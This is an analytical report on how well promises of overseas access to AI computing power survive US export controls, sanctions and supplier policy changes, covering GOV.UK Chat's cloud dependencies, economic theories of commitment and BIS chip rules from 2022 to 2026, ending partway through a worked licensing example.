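# How durable are promises of overseas access to computing power under export controls, sanctions and supplier policy changes?

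## What overseas compute access commitments are and how they can be withdrawn

An overseas compute access commitment is a promise that a user in one country will have access to computing power that a company or government in another country controls. Compute means the processing capacity, mainly specialised AI chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. The promise may be made in a contract, an export licence, a treaty or a public statement. It may cover the chips themselves, cloud capacity, or a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's machines and which customers use over the internet without holding a copy. The promise's durability is how well it holds when the supplier or its government changes the rules.

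### One user and its suppliers

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app. It answers questions such as how to apply for a tax reference number, using only the government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) quietly opened it to the app's users in spring 2026, then launched it publicly in May (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that month.

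*GOV.UK Chat*, a public record issued in October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists the parts of the GOV.UK chatbot. A question goes from the user's phone to a program on servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud arm of the US company Amazon, and into a database there. An Amazon model called Titan turns the question into a string of numbers. A search index, also at AWS, holds some 700,000 passages from about 100,000 government web pages and picks out those closest in meaning to the question. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the US company Anthropic, then uses these passages to write an answer. Claude runs on Bedrock, which Defra's *AWS Bedrock* describes as a cloud service offering several companies' models through one interface. The chatbot reached Claude through Amazon's region in Ireland. The team analyses the results in a Google product.

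All this runs on AI chips that the British government neither owns nor sees. Amazon obtains the chips, replaces those that fail, and updates their drivers and firmware, the low-level software they need to work.

The effect of a withdrawal depends on which layer it hits. If only Anthropic withdrew Claude, the government would need a new model but would keep its pages, code, index and test questions with ideal answers. It has changed supplier before. The tool first ran on OpenAI technology, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). The team wrote in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) that the design lets it move to new models as they appear. But a planned upgrade is easier to handle than a sudden withdrawal, and the developers have tied the software more closely to Anthropic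 for convenience. According to the design note *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), they started with an AWS interface that treated several companies' models alike, then chose Anthropic's own software kit after running into the interface's limits.

Losing Titan would be a different nuisance: the team would have to rebuild the index, because other models of this kind cannot use the numbers Titan produces. If the team lost the AWS account, it would lose the program, the database, the index and both models at once. The official fallback is ordinary search on GOV.UK, but the same event could damage that too, because the chatbot runs on GOV.UK's standard hosting platform, which is also at AWS. Hersey (2025), in *UK government’s flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust*, remarked that a deal struck in the name of AI sovereignty had apparently produced a chatbot based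 entirely on US technology.

Like Britain, the EU relies heavily on foreign cloud providers. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. The Commission lists several risks, including that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt service.

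### Owned chips, rented capacity and hosted models

If a supplier cuts off a ministry or company that owns chips in a domestic data centre, the customer keeps the machines, the installed software and any models it has downloaded. The chips keep working unless software on them has to renew its licence with the vendor. But the customer stops receiving spare parts, driver updates, security fixes, engineers' help and newer chips. Its capacity shrinks as parts fail, and the remaining equipment becomes outdated.

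A foreign government can still restrict what happens to hardware after the buyer owns it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial goods with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. The tenth prohibition in those regulations, set out in BIS's *General Prohibitions*, forbids anyone to sell, move, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. In the US government's view, then, a repair firm that learns a reseller shipped a batch of chips illegally may not service those chips, even if the present owner bought them in good faith.

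A customer who rents computing capacity remotely has only an account, which the operator can close. The customer then keeps only the data, code and models it trained itself that it has already copied elsewhere. Large datasets take time to move, so the amount a customer can save depends on how much warning it gets. Putting the data centre in the customer's own country gives only limited protection, because a foreign operator that holds the administrative keys can still lock the customer out.

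When a supplier withdraws a hosted model, the user keeps less than it would with any other form of access. It has its own software and any records it kept of past questions and answers, but any version the supplier tuned for it normally stays on the supplier's machines. No other model is an exact substitute, because a different model responds differently to the same instructions, so the user has to test everything again. Users can avoid depending on a hosted model by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for download, but they still need chips to run them. Many services combine forms of access. GOV.UK Chat, for example, rents computing capacity and also calls a hosted model.

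### Four forms of promise

A commercial contract binds the supplier and the customer, and either can end it under its terms. Cloud companies' standard terms commonly let the company suspend an account immediately if the law requires it or the customer breaks the usage rules. Many contracts also contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. The supplier's government is not a party to the contract, but it can end the arrangement in practice by making supply illegal.

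An export licence permits a shipment but does not oblige anyone to deliver it. Under BIS licensing rules, the licensee for an export from the United States is normally the exporter, not the foreign data centre that depends on the licence. The licence specifies the goods, uses and parties, caps the quantity and value of hardware, and generally lasts four years, though BIS may grant longer for multi-year projects. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence "without notice", and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. A company still waiting for a licence has more procedural protection, because BIS must explain why it intends to refuse, as far as national security allows, and give the company 20 days to reply.

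BIS can revoke an export licence even if no one has done anything wrong. BIS (2011) amended the text to clarify that it may revoke a licence to stop transactions in which the United States later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". Licence exceptions, standing permissions to export without applying for a licence, can also be revised, suspended or revoked, according to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

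An export licence's conditions can bind the foreign user closely, even though the user does not hold the licence. Under a January 2026 BIS rule, applicants for certain advanced-chip licences must show that the recipient will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. Applicants must also list remote users located in or owned from any of eight places, including China and Russia.

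An agreement between governments legally binds the states that sign it only if they intended it to, and the usual memorandum of understanding is not binding. Such an agreement does not by itself compel a private company to sell. A state can leave a treaty by following the treaty's withdrawal procedure, or simply stop acting on a non-binding text, and the other government rarely has a court where it can challenge the decision.

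The last type of commitment is a public pledge, such as a company's announcement that it will keep serving a region or an agency's statement that it will not enforce a rule. A pledge binds the speaker mainly through reputation, and the speaker can withdraw it. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said its new guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules to stop their ongoing use of advanced chips. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, pointed out that this assurance lasts only "until further notice from BIS" and that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator.

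Most real arrangements combine several of these. For example, a university might have a five-year cloud contract with a local company. The company's chips might have arrived under an American exporter's four-year licence, and the country's government might have signed a memorandum with Washington, but the university has probably read only the cloud contract.

### How export controls, sanctions and supplier policy reach a foreign user

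Export controls affect foreign users by requiring suppliers to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technology to particular countries or users. Under US law, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. A new licence requirement can therefore make routine supply subject to approval. It applies to spare parts and software updates as well as new machines if they fall within its terms. BIS can also notify an individual company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule.

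These rules apply to chips abroad in two ways. US-origin goods remain covered when their owner re-exports them or, in some cases, transfers them to someone else in the same country. Many foreign-made chips are also covered because of how they were made. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced chip from a foreign factory falls within US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory or an essential piece of its equipment, which can include testing equipment, is itself such a product. Because leading chipmakers rely on American design software and machinery, a chip made in Taiwan for a Malaysian buyer can need US approval even if it never enters the United States.

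US export controls can still apply after chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 chip rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing to data centres that later begin selling large amounts of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. American officials cannot freely enter a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, for example, but they have leverage over its owner, who will want more chips.

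Sanctions can cut off a foreign user by forbidding suppliers to deal with that user, its owners or its country. They apply whatever the technology, so they can stop an email account as easily as an AI cluster, and they also block payment. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list. It also treats an unlisted company as blocked if listed persons together own half or more of it. Under secondary sanctions, outsiders who deal with the target risk penalties themselves, so even a cloud provider that does no business in the United States has reason to hesitate. OFAC can license exceptions, including short periods for winding down existing dealings.

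A supplier can restrict foreign users' access without any government involvement, through its acceptable-use rules, its lists of supported countries and owners, or its decisions to retire products. Policy changes can also affect users whose accounts stay open. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company required 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, a change it admitted hurt it with customers. A public body whose own rules forbid such retention would have lost the use of that model.

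### Judging how well a promise held

Five questions allow a fair comparison between, say, a cancelled chip shipment and a blocked cloud account.

- How much notice did the user get? The clock starts when the user learns of the change, which may be well after the supplier does.
- Did existing service continue, or did the change hit current users as well as new ones? A savings clause lets transactions already under way finish under the old rules, and practice varies. In 2013, when the US government moved some items from the State Department's control to BIS's, it let exporters go on using State Department approvals they already had. In September 1998 the Commerce Department was harsher with old re-export permissions that had no end date: it revoked those for countries it classed as supporting terrorism the same day, and gave the others two months.
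- Who decided? A supplier may do exactly what the law demands or a good deal more, and the line blurs quickly, as when Anthropic responded to a June 2026 order about foreign nationals by disabling two models for all customers.
- Did access return, when, and on what terms? Restoration after three weeks is little comfort to someone who had to rebuild on another system in the second.
- What compensation was due, and did anyone pay it? A refund of unused fees is common enough to expect and usually far smaller than the cost of moving or of lost work.

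Whether a customer keeps access to computing power is a separate question from whether the supplier keeps its commitments or pays compensation. Chips that a customer owns may run for years after the supplier has broken all its commitments to maintain them. A cloud customer may lose the service and get a full refund on the same day.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory, mainly from economics and political science, can explain when a supplier or a state gains by keeping its promises, but not how often it keeps them. The record of rule changes is public and exact, but enforcement can differ widely from the written rules. BIS states, for example, that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Government agreements show what states were willing to put in writing. Court rulings are the best evidence on compensation, but they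 cover only disputes that someone thought worth the cost of a lawsuit and then failed to settle.

Older industries have a longer record of governments changing the terms of cross-border service. These changes have affected telephone, satellite and internet companies, the owners of undersea cables, and firms subject to data localisation laws, which require them to store or process certain data inside a country. The comparison with computing power is loose in places, because a cable lasts for decades and an AI chip becomes outdated in a few years. Contracts and ownership structures designed to survive a cut-off are the most direct evidence about remedies, though those that have never been tested by a shock can be judged only on how they are drafted.

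Known cut-offs are a poor guide to how often access promises fail, because newspapers report when a company loses its cloud account but not when service continues as usual or a supplier quietly obtains a licence to keep providing it. Twenty known cut-offs could therefore mean twenty failures among forty promises put to the test, or among ten thousand. Most supply contracts are also secret, so outsiders can often see that service stopped but cannot tell whether the supplier broke its promise or had never made one that covered the case.

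## Theories of why access promises are kept or broken

A government can sincerely promise foreign users access to computing power and still have good reason to break the promise later. Economists call this a commitment problem. The supplier's government wants foreigners to buy its companies' chips and cloud services, so it promises that supply will continue. Customers then spend money they cannot recover if supply stops, writing software for one company's system, training staff on it and retiring their old system. Later, a war, an election or a discovery about the technology changes what the government wants, so that it would gain by cutting supply. No higher authority can make it keep its promise. Customers who expect this buy less or pay for a backup, so the government also loses by being unable to bind itself.

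### Reputation and constraint

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem in loans to English kings. A king who had borrowed money could keep it. In 1604–05 the Crown made its subjects lend it almost £112,000, supposedly for a year, and more than £20,000 was still unpaid in December 1609.

A reputation for repaying debts can make a ruler's promises believable, because lenders refuse new loans to someone who defaults. But this fails when the ruler's survival is at stake, since a king who may soon lose his throne cares little about future credit. It can also fail when another source of money appears, as when Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A compute supplier's government is in a similar position when chips are scarce, because other buyers will take whatever it withholds from one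 country.

The alternative is a constraint the ruler cannot remove alone. After England's revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lend. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. War had increased the government's need for money, but that need alone would not have persuaded people to lend.

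The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise or revoke an export licence without notice. In this respect it seems similar to the English Crown before 1688, which could change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent. Congress could limit BIS's power, but it doesn't represent foreign users. Their best advocates in Washington are the American companies that sell to them.

### Hostages and hold-up

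The economist Oliver Williamson, whom North and Weingast quote, advised parties to a deal to exchange "credible commitments" before either could take advantage of the other. One such commitment is a hostage, something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its promise. A cloud company might deposit a large bond that the customer keeps if service stops. The bond discourages the company from breaking its promise and covers some of the customer's losses if it does. But it deters only the party that posted it. The US government could order the company to stop service without directly losing anything itself, even though the company would lose its bond.

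A supplier can also exploit a customer without ending the service. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analysed "post-contractual opportunistic behavior", which economists now usually call hold-up. It is possible when one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. If moving to another supplier would cost a customer 50, its present supplier can raise the price by almost 50 before the customer gains by leaving. Governments can use the same kind of dependence to make political demands. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over British food safety standards.

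### The obsolescing bargain

In the 1970s, Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described what he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a foreign company to develop its oil offers generous terms. Once the company has paid for wells and pipelines, it cannot move them, so the government can raise taxes or nationalise the business.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East with the "sovereign AI" products that companies now sell to governments. They concede that the comparison is imperfect because oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one.

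This difference weakens the host government. It can seize a foreign-owned data centre as easily as a refinery, but without the supplier's support the data centre loses much of its value within a few years. Vernon's sequence is reversed for a customer using compute remotely, because the customer makes the investments that cannot move and the supplier's side gains power over time. Such a customer should bargain for notice and exit terms before it signs, when it can still go elsewhere.

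### Chokepoints

Some governments can cut off users far outside their territory. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute this to the shape of economic networks. Users tend to join the service that most others already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

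Besides authority over the hub, the government needs laws and agencies at home that can compel the hub's owner to act. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could cut countries off from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers. The United States could also collect information from internet companies but had no domestic institutions for forcing them to cut other countries off the internet.

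The US government has since found a suitable law for restricting access to the most capable AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as closing a chokepoint, where the hub is a few firms' products and the clouds that serve them. Farrell and Newman's theory applies less well to ordinary commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. An open-weight model that a user has already downloaded is closer to such a commodity, but the chips needed to run it are not.

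### When a cut-off pays

These theories suggest a simple condition. A government will cut off a foreign user when

**expected security or bargaining gain > lost sales + retaliation + lost trust**

The security gain is the harm the government expects to prevent, such as a cyberattack using the model. The bargaining gain is the concessions it can extract by cutting off access or threatening to. The costs on the right count only to the extent that they affect the people making the decision. Lost sales, for instance, hurt companies first and then affect officials through lobbying and lower tax revenue.

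Distrust can lead even allies to build costly alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny access to GPS and its assurances were "never fully credible".

| Quantity | Terms that can change it | What terms cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Security gain | User screening, audits and limits on resale, which reduce the danger that a cut-off would remove | A war, or the discovery of a dangerous new use |
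| Bargaining gain | Notice, portable software and a second operator, which reduce the harm a threat can do | The buyer's need for a product that only one country makes |
| Lost sales | Large future orders that lapse after a cut-off | Demand from other customers for the same chips |
| Retaliation | A treaty linking compute access to goods the supplier's country needs | Whether the buyer's government dares to withhold those goods |
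| Lost trust | Published criteria and a duty to consult, which make a breach obvious | How much the government of the day values its reputation |

Paying in advance can work against the buyer, because a supplier that already has the money loses less by cutting off access, unless it must give a refund. A promise to pay damages if access is cut off gives the supplier a reason to lobby against an order restricting access and to interpret it narrowly, but a force majeure clause may excuse the supplier from paying.

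Terms that reduce the buyer's loss are easier to obtain than terms that restrain a government. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of work on AI sovereignty, recommends portable workloads, access to more than one operator and agreed exit conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies.

They also want AI companies to build ways of preserving access for allied hospitals, utilities and cyber-defence agencies during a general restriction. The same tools could make it politically easier for a government to cut off foreigners alone, because doing so would anger fewer voters. In June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from American users, so American customers lost the models too.

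The condition also applies to partial measures. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that a dominant country would often adjust the flow of AI subtly, as large oil suppliers have done with oil. Slow licences or smaller chip allocations might bring much of the bargaining gain of a cut-off with little loss of trust, and they would not appear in a list of cut-offs.

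### The buyer's calculation

A buyer cannot control the supplier's government, but it can decide how much to pay for protection. Take some invented numbers. Remote access costs 100 a year, and a cut-off would cost the buyer another 600. A locally operated service costs 120 a year, but a cut-off would cost only 200, because the local operator could keep the machines running. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the expected yearly costs are:

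- remote: 100 + 600*p*
- local: 120 + 200*p*

The two options cost the same when the risk is *p* = (120 − 100) / (600 − 200) = 5%. Remote access is cheaper at a 2% risk (112 against 124), and the local service is cheaper at 10% (140 against 160).

The answer depends heavily on how much protection the local service really gives. *Sovereign AI* (2025) warns that keeping data in the country does not remove dependence on foreign cloud services and models. If a cut-off would cost the local service's customer 400 instead of 200, the break-even risk doubles to 10%. A ministry that could not survive a loss of 600 might still choose the local service when the risk is below break-even, much as homeowners buy fire insurance. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht favours combining domestic systems somewhat behind the best with deals to import the most capable models from several suppliers.

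None of these theories gives a value for *p*, and a buyer can learn little about it from their own experience. The chance of ten unbroken years is about 90% if the annual risk is 1%, 60% if it is 5%, and 35% if it is 10%. So a customer who has had ten years of unbroken access could easily be facing a risk well above or below the break-even point. The risks are also unlikely to be the same every year. They rise together in a crisis, when many customers want the same replacement and a threat to cut supply gives the most leverage.

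### Sharing compute with countries that cannot buy it

Protection can be expensive for a small country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity to run AI models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes public computing facilities open to developing countries, with help from development banks and donors.

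The form of sharing affects how easily a donor can withdraw it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing resources, access and profits. A donor can stop future profit payments or close an online account more easily than it can recover chips it has delivered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project among allies in which members would either use a model through a central US-led service or receive a copy to run through a licensed local body. A local copy would be harder to withdraw but also easier to steal or misuse, so the donor has more reason to refuse to provide one.

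### Does mutual dependence deter cut-offs?

The US AI industry depends on other countries. American chip designers and cloud companies need Asian factories, memory and assembly, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye have long argued that such ties make both sides vulnerable and coercion less effective. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that allies refused access to the best American models should be willing to stop sending chips and turn to China. Winter-Levy and Leicht prefer a bargain in which each side keeps something the other needs. They see Pax Silica, a US initiative that trades technology access for contributions to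 the chip supply chain, as a start.

Yet Woodward and Rogoyski also explain why the dependence is lopsided. AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled", because a hosted model runs on the supplier's machines every time someone uses it. A ministry can therefore lose its model in an afternoon, while an embargo on new chipmaking machines would take much longer to hurt the United States, because factories could keep using the ones they have. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that foreign revenue gives American companies a strong incentive to maintain service, but the June 2026 order overrode that incentive.

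Some evidence of what officials weigh comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, for which Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their 2022–2024 negotiations over ASML's sales to China. Washington could have claimed authority over the machines from the start under its foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table". The former US officials mainly cited the value of alliances as their reason for waiting, and some worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, which should have been among their reasons if mutual dependence had deterred them.

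The Dutch threat was weak because ASML needs American technology, including a light source made in San Diego. Stopping deliveries would have ruined the company along with its customers. Dylan concludes that a country has leverage only if it controls something hard to replace, would lose less than its opponent from withholding it, and could withstand the opponent's response.

These interviews support including lost trust and lost future sales in the cut-off condition, but give little support for including retaliation. However, they concern one dispute about sales to a third country, and officials of an administration that had promised to repair alliances. Officials who care less about allies might act sooner, or might fear retaliation more if the other side could bear the consequences of retaliating.

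A coalition of countries could be stronger than the Netherlands alone. Brown, in *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast*, summarises a theory that medieval rulers encouraged foreign merchants to form guilds because merchants who could punish a broken promise together were more willing to trade. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have enough capital, technology and market size between them to preserve meaningful independence. But they would have to refuse separate deals, and their strategies already differ. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe Britain as seeking ever closer alignment with the American AI industry, while Malaysia seeks investment from both the United States and China.

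## US chip export rules and their effect on existing data centres, 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the United States changed its export rules for AI chips more than ten times. Nearly all the changes concerned new shipments, and foreign data centres could keep using the chips they already had. The main exception, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires some foreign data centres to have a US licence to keep renting out chips they own. BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its control.

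Foreign buyers have no right to advance notice of these changes. American agencies must normally propose a rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these requirements, as BIS noted in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS often issues an "interim final rule" and invites comments after it takes effect.

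### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on October 7, 2022, and they took effect in stages over the next two weeks. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required a licence to send China advanced AI chips or computers containing them. Chinese data centres could keep running the chips they had. But suppliers also needed a licence for almost any item under US jurisdiction that they knew would help run or repair a supercomputer in China, so owners of existing supercomputers could no longer count on American parts.

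BIS extended the controls to Macau effective January 17, 2023, two weeks before the deadline for public comments, according to LexBlog's *BIS Includes Macau Under Semiconductor Export Controls Implemented Against China* (2023).

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which judged chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

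The 2023 rules extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to dozens more countries. They also required a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy the chips without a licence. This requirement began on November 17, 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

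Buyers had about a month between the announcement and the date the rules took effect. BIS also created an exception for some less powerful chips. An exporter could notify the government of a sale to China or another arms-embargoed country and learn within 25 days whether it could proceed or needed a licence, according to National Law Review.

The 2022 and 2023 rules did not stop Chinese firms from renting the restricted chips in data centres abroad. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data-centre companies in South-East Asia could therefore buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers without seeking US government permission for the rental.

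BIS kept amending the controls in 2024 and early 2025, but these amendments mattered more to chipmakers than to data centres already in operation. It issued corrections in April 2024 (*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*) and extended the controls to more foreign-made products that December (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*). In January 2025 it told chip factories and packaging companies how to check their customers (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*).

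### The AI Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce it

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required export licences worldwide and gave many countries a fixed allocation of total processing performance (TPP), against which BIS would count licensed exports. A data-centre company that passed a security review could get its own allocation, separate from its host country's. Small buyers would not need either allocation, because an exception allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

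According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies had 120 days from publication on January 15, 2025, to comply with most provisions, and a year for a few. Exceptions that helped exporters were available immediately. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* summarises a savings clause that let shipments already on their way on May 15 finish under the old rules until June 16. BIS described the allocations as part of a three-year roadmap that would give the industry predictability.

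On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This helped most foreign buyers, but the licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters who ignored it during that time had only a press release as permission.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS had sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But buyers could not be sure that a later administration would take the same view.

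### The January and May 2026 changes

On January 15, 2026, BIS made it easier to get a licence to export some chips to China. It had previously applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

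The change covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a data centre in Shanghai had a better chance of a licence than its owner's subsidiary in Malaysia.

A licence did not guarantee that the buyer would get the chips. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment. The exporter also had to certify that it would not fill the Chinese order if doing so delayed any American customer's order, including one placed later. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A shortage in the United States could therefore stop deliveries without BIS revoking the licence.

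On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force. Exporters had asked because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed that requirement, and BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips such companies had received in the year between BIS's decision on the Diffusion Rule and this clarification.

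In the same guidance, BIS gave bona fide data-centre operators an "until further notice" assurance that covered using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips. Operators who rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned firms had that assurance for less than six months before BIS issued a new rule about them.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the text of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Companies that had read The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had some warning that it was coming. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

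The rule restricts which customers data centres in any country may serve with covered chips, and it requires licences for new chips going to five more countries.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. BIS's regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS decides licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

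A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import more than twice that amount each year without a licence, but that limit measured chips received in a year, whereas the 12 million TPP threshold measures capacity provided to certain customers.

**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centres together if they work as a single unit, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate computing capacity.

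A data centre might buy chips for local customers, then take on a large Chinese customer two years later. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a licence, even if it was not involved in the original purchase. Secondhand chips are riskier to buy because the restriction still applies after they are resold.

**Existing services.** A data centre that already provided a significant volume to such companies before the rule appeared may continue only if it obtains a licence within 90 days of November 19, 2026. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences, but BIS's text gives the 90 days to data centres already providing the service. Operators must obtain a licence in that time, not just apply for one,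 so they depend on how quickly BIS decides.

A licence might not settle whether an operator's earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster say the rule includes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that relied on BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 may therefore want to consult a lawyer before describing its existing business in an application.

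A separate savings clause gives qualifying shipments that were already en route when the rule took effect 30 days to finish under the old rules. It does little for a buyer who had signed a contract and paid a deposit for chips that the supplier had not yet sent, which is common when large orders take months to fill.

Advanced chips going to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in its system.

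Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. This gives Malaysian users who want dependable growth in capacity a new reason to rent from an American company, even though a rented account gives them weaker protection.

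The rule also makes it harder for some designers in the five countries to have their own advanced chips made abroad, because it narrows the ways a factory can show that a chip falls outside the strictest controls. Finally, it removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

A Malaysian company with no Chinese or American parent had to adjust its plans repeatedly. In 2024 it could buy chips without a licence. In January 2025 it learned that large purchases would need one from mid-May, but in May it learned that they would not. In November 2026 it did need a licence, and the Diffusion Rule's exception for smaller purchases was not available.

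### An example of the November rule

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company owns 2,000 H100s. Since 2025 it has rented 900 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent, which uses them to train language models. Nvidia rates the H100's standard server version, called SXM, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The calculation is:

- one chip: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP
- the 900 rented chips: 900 × 15,824 = about 14.2 million TPP
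- all 2,000 chips: 2,000 × 15,824 = about 31.6 million TPP

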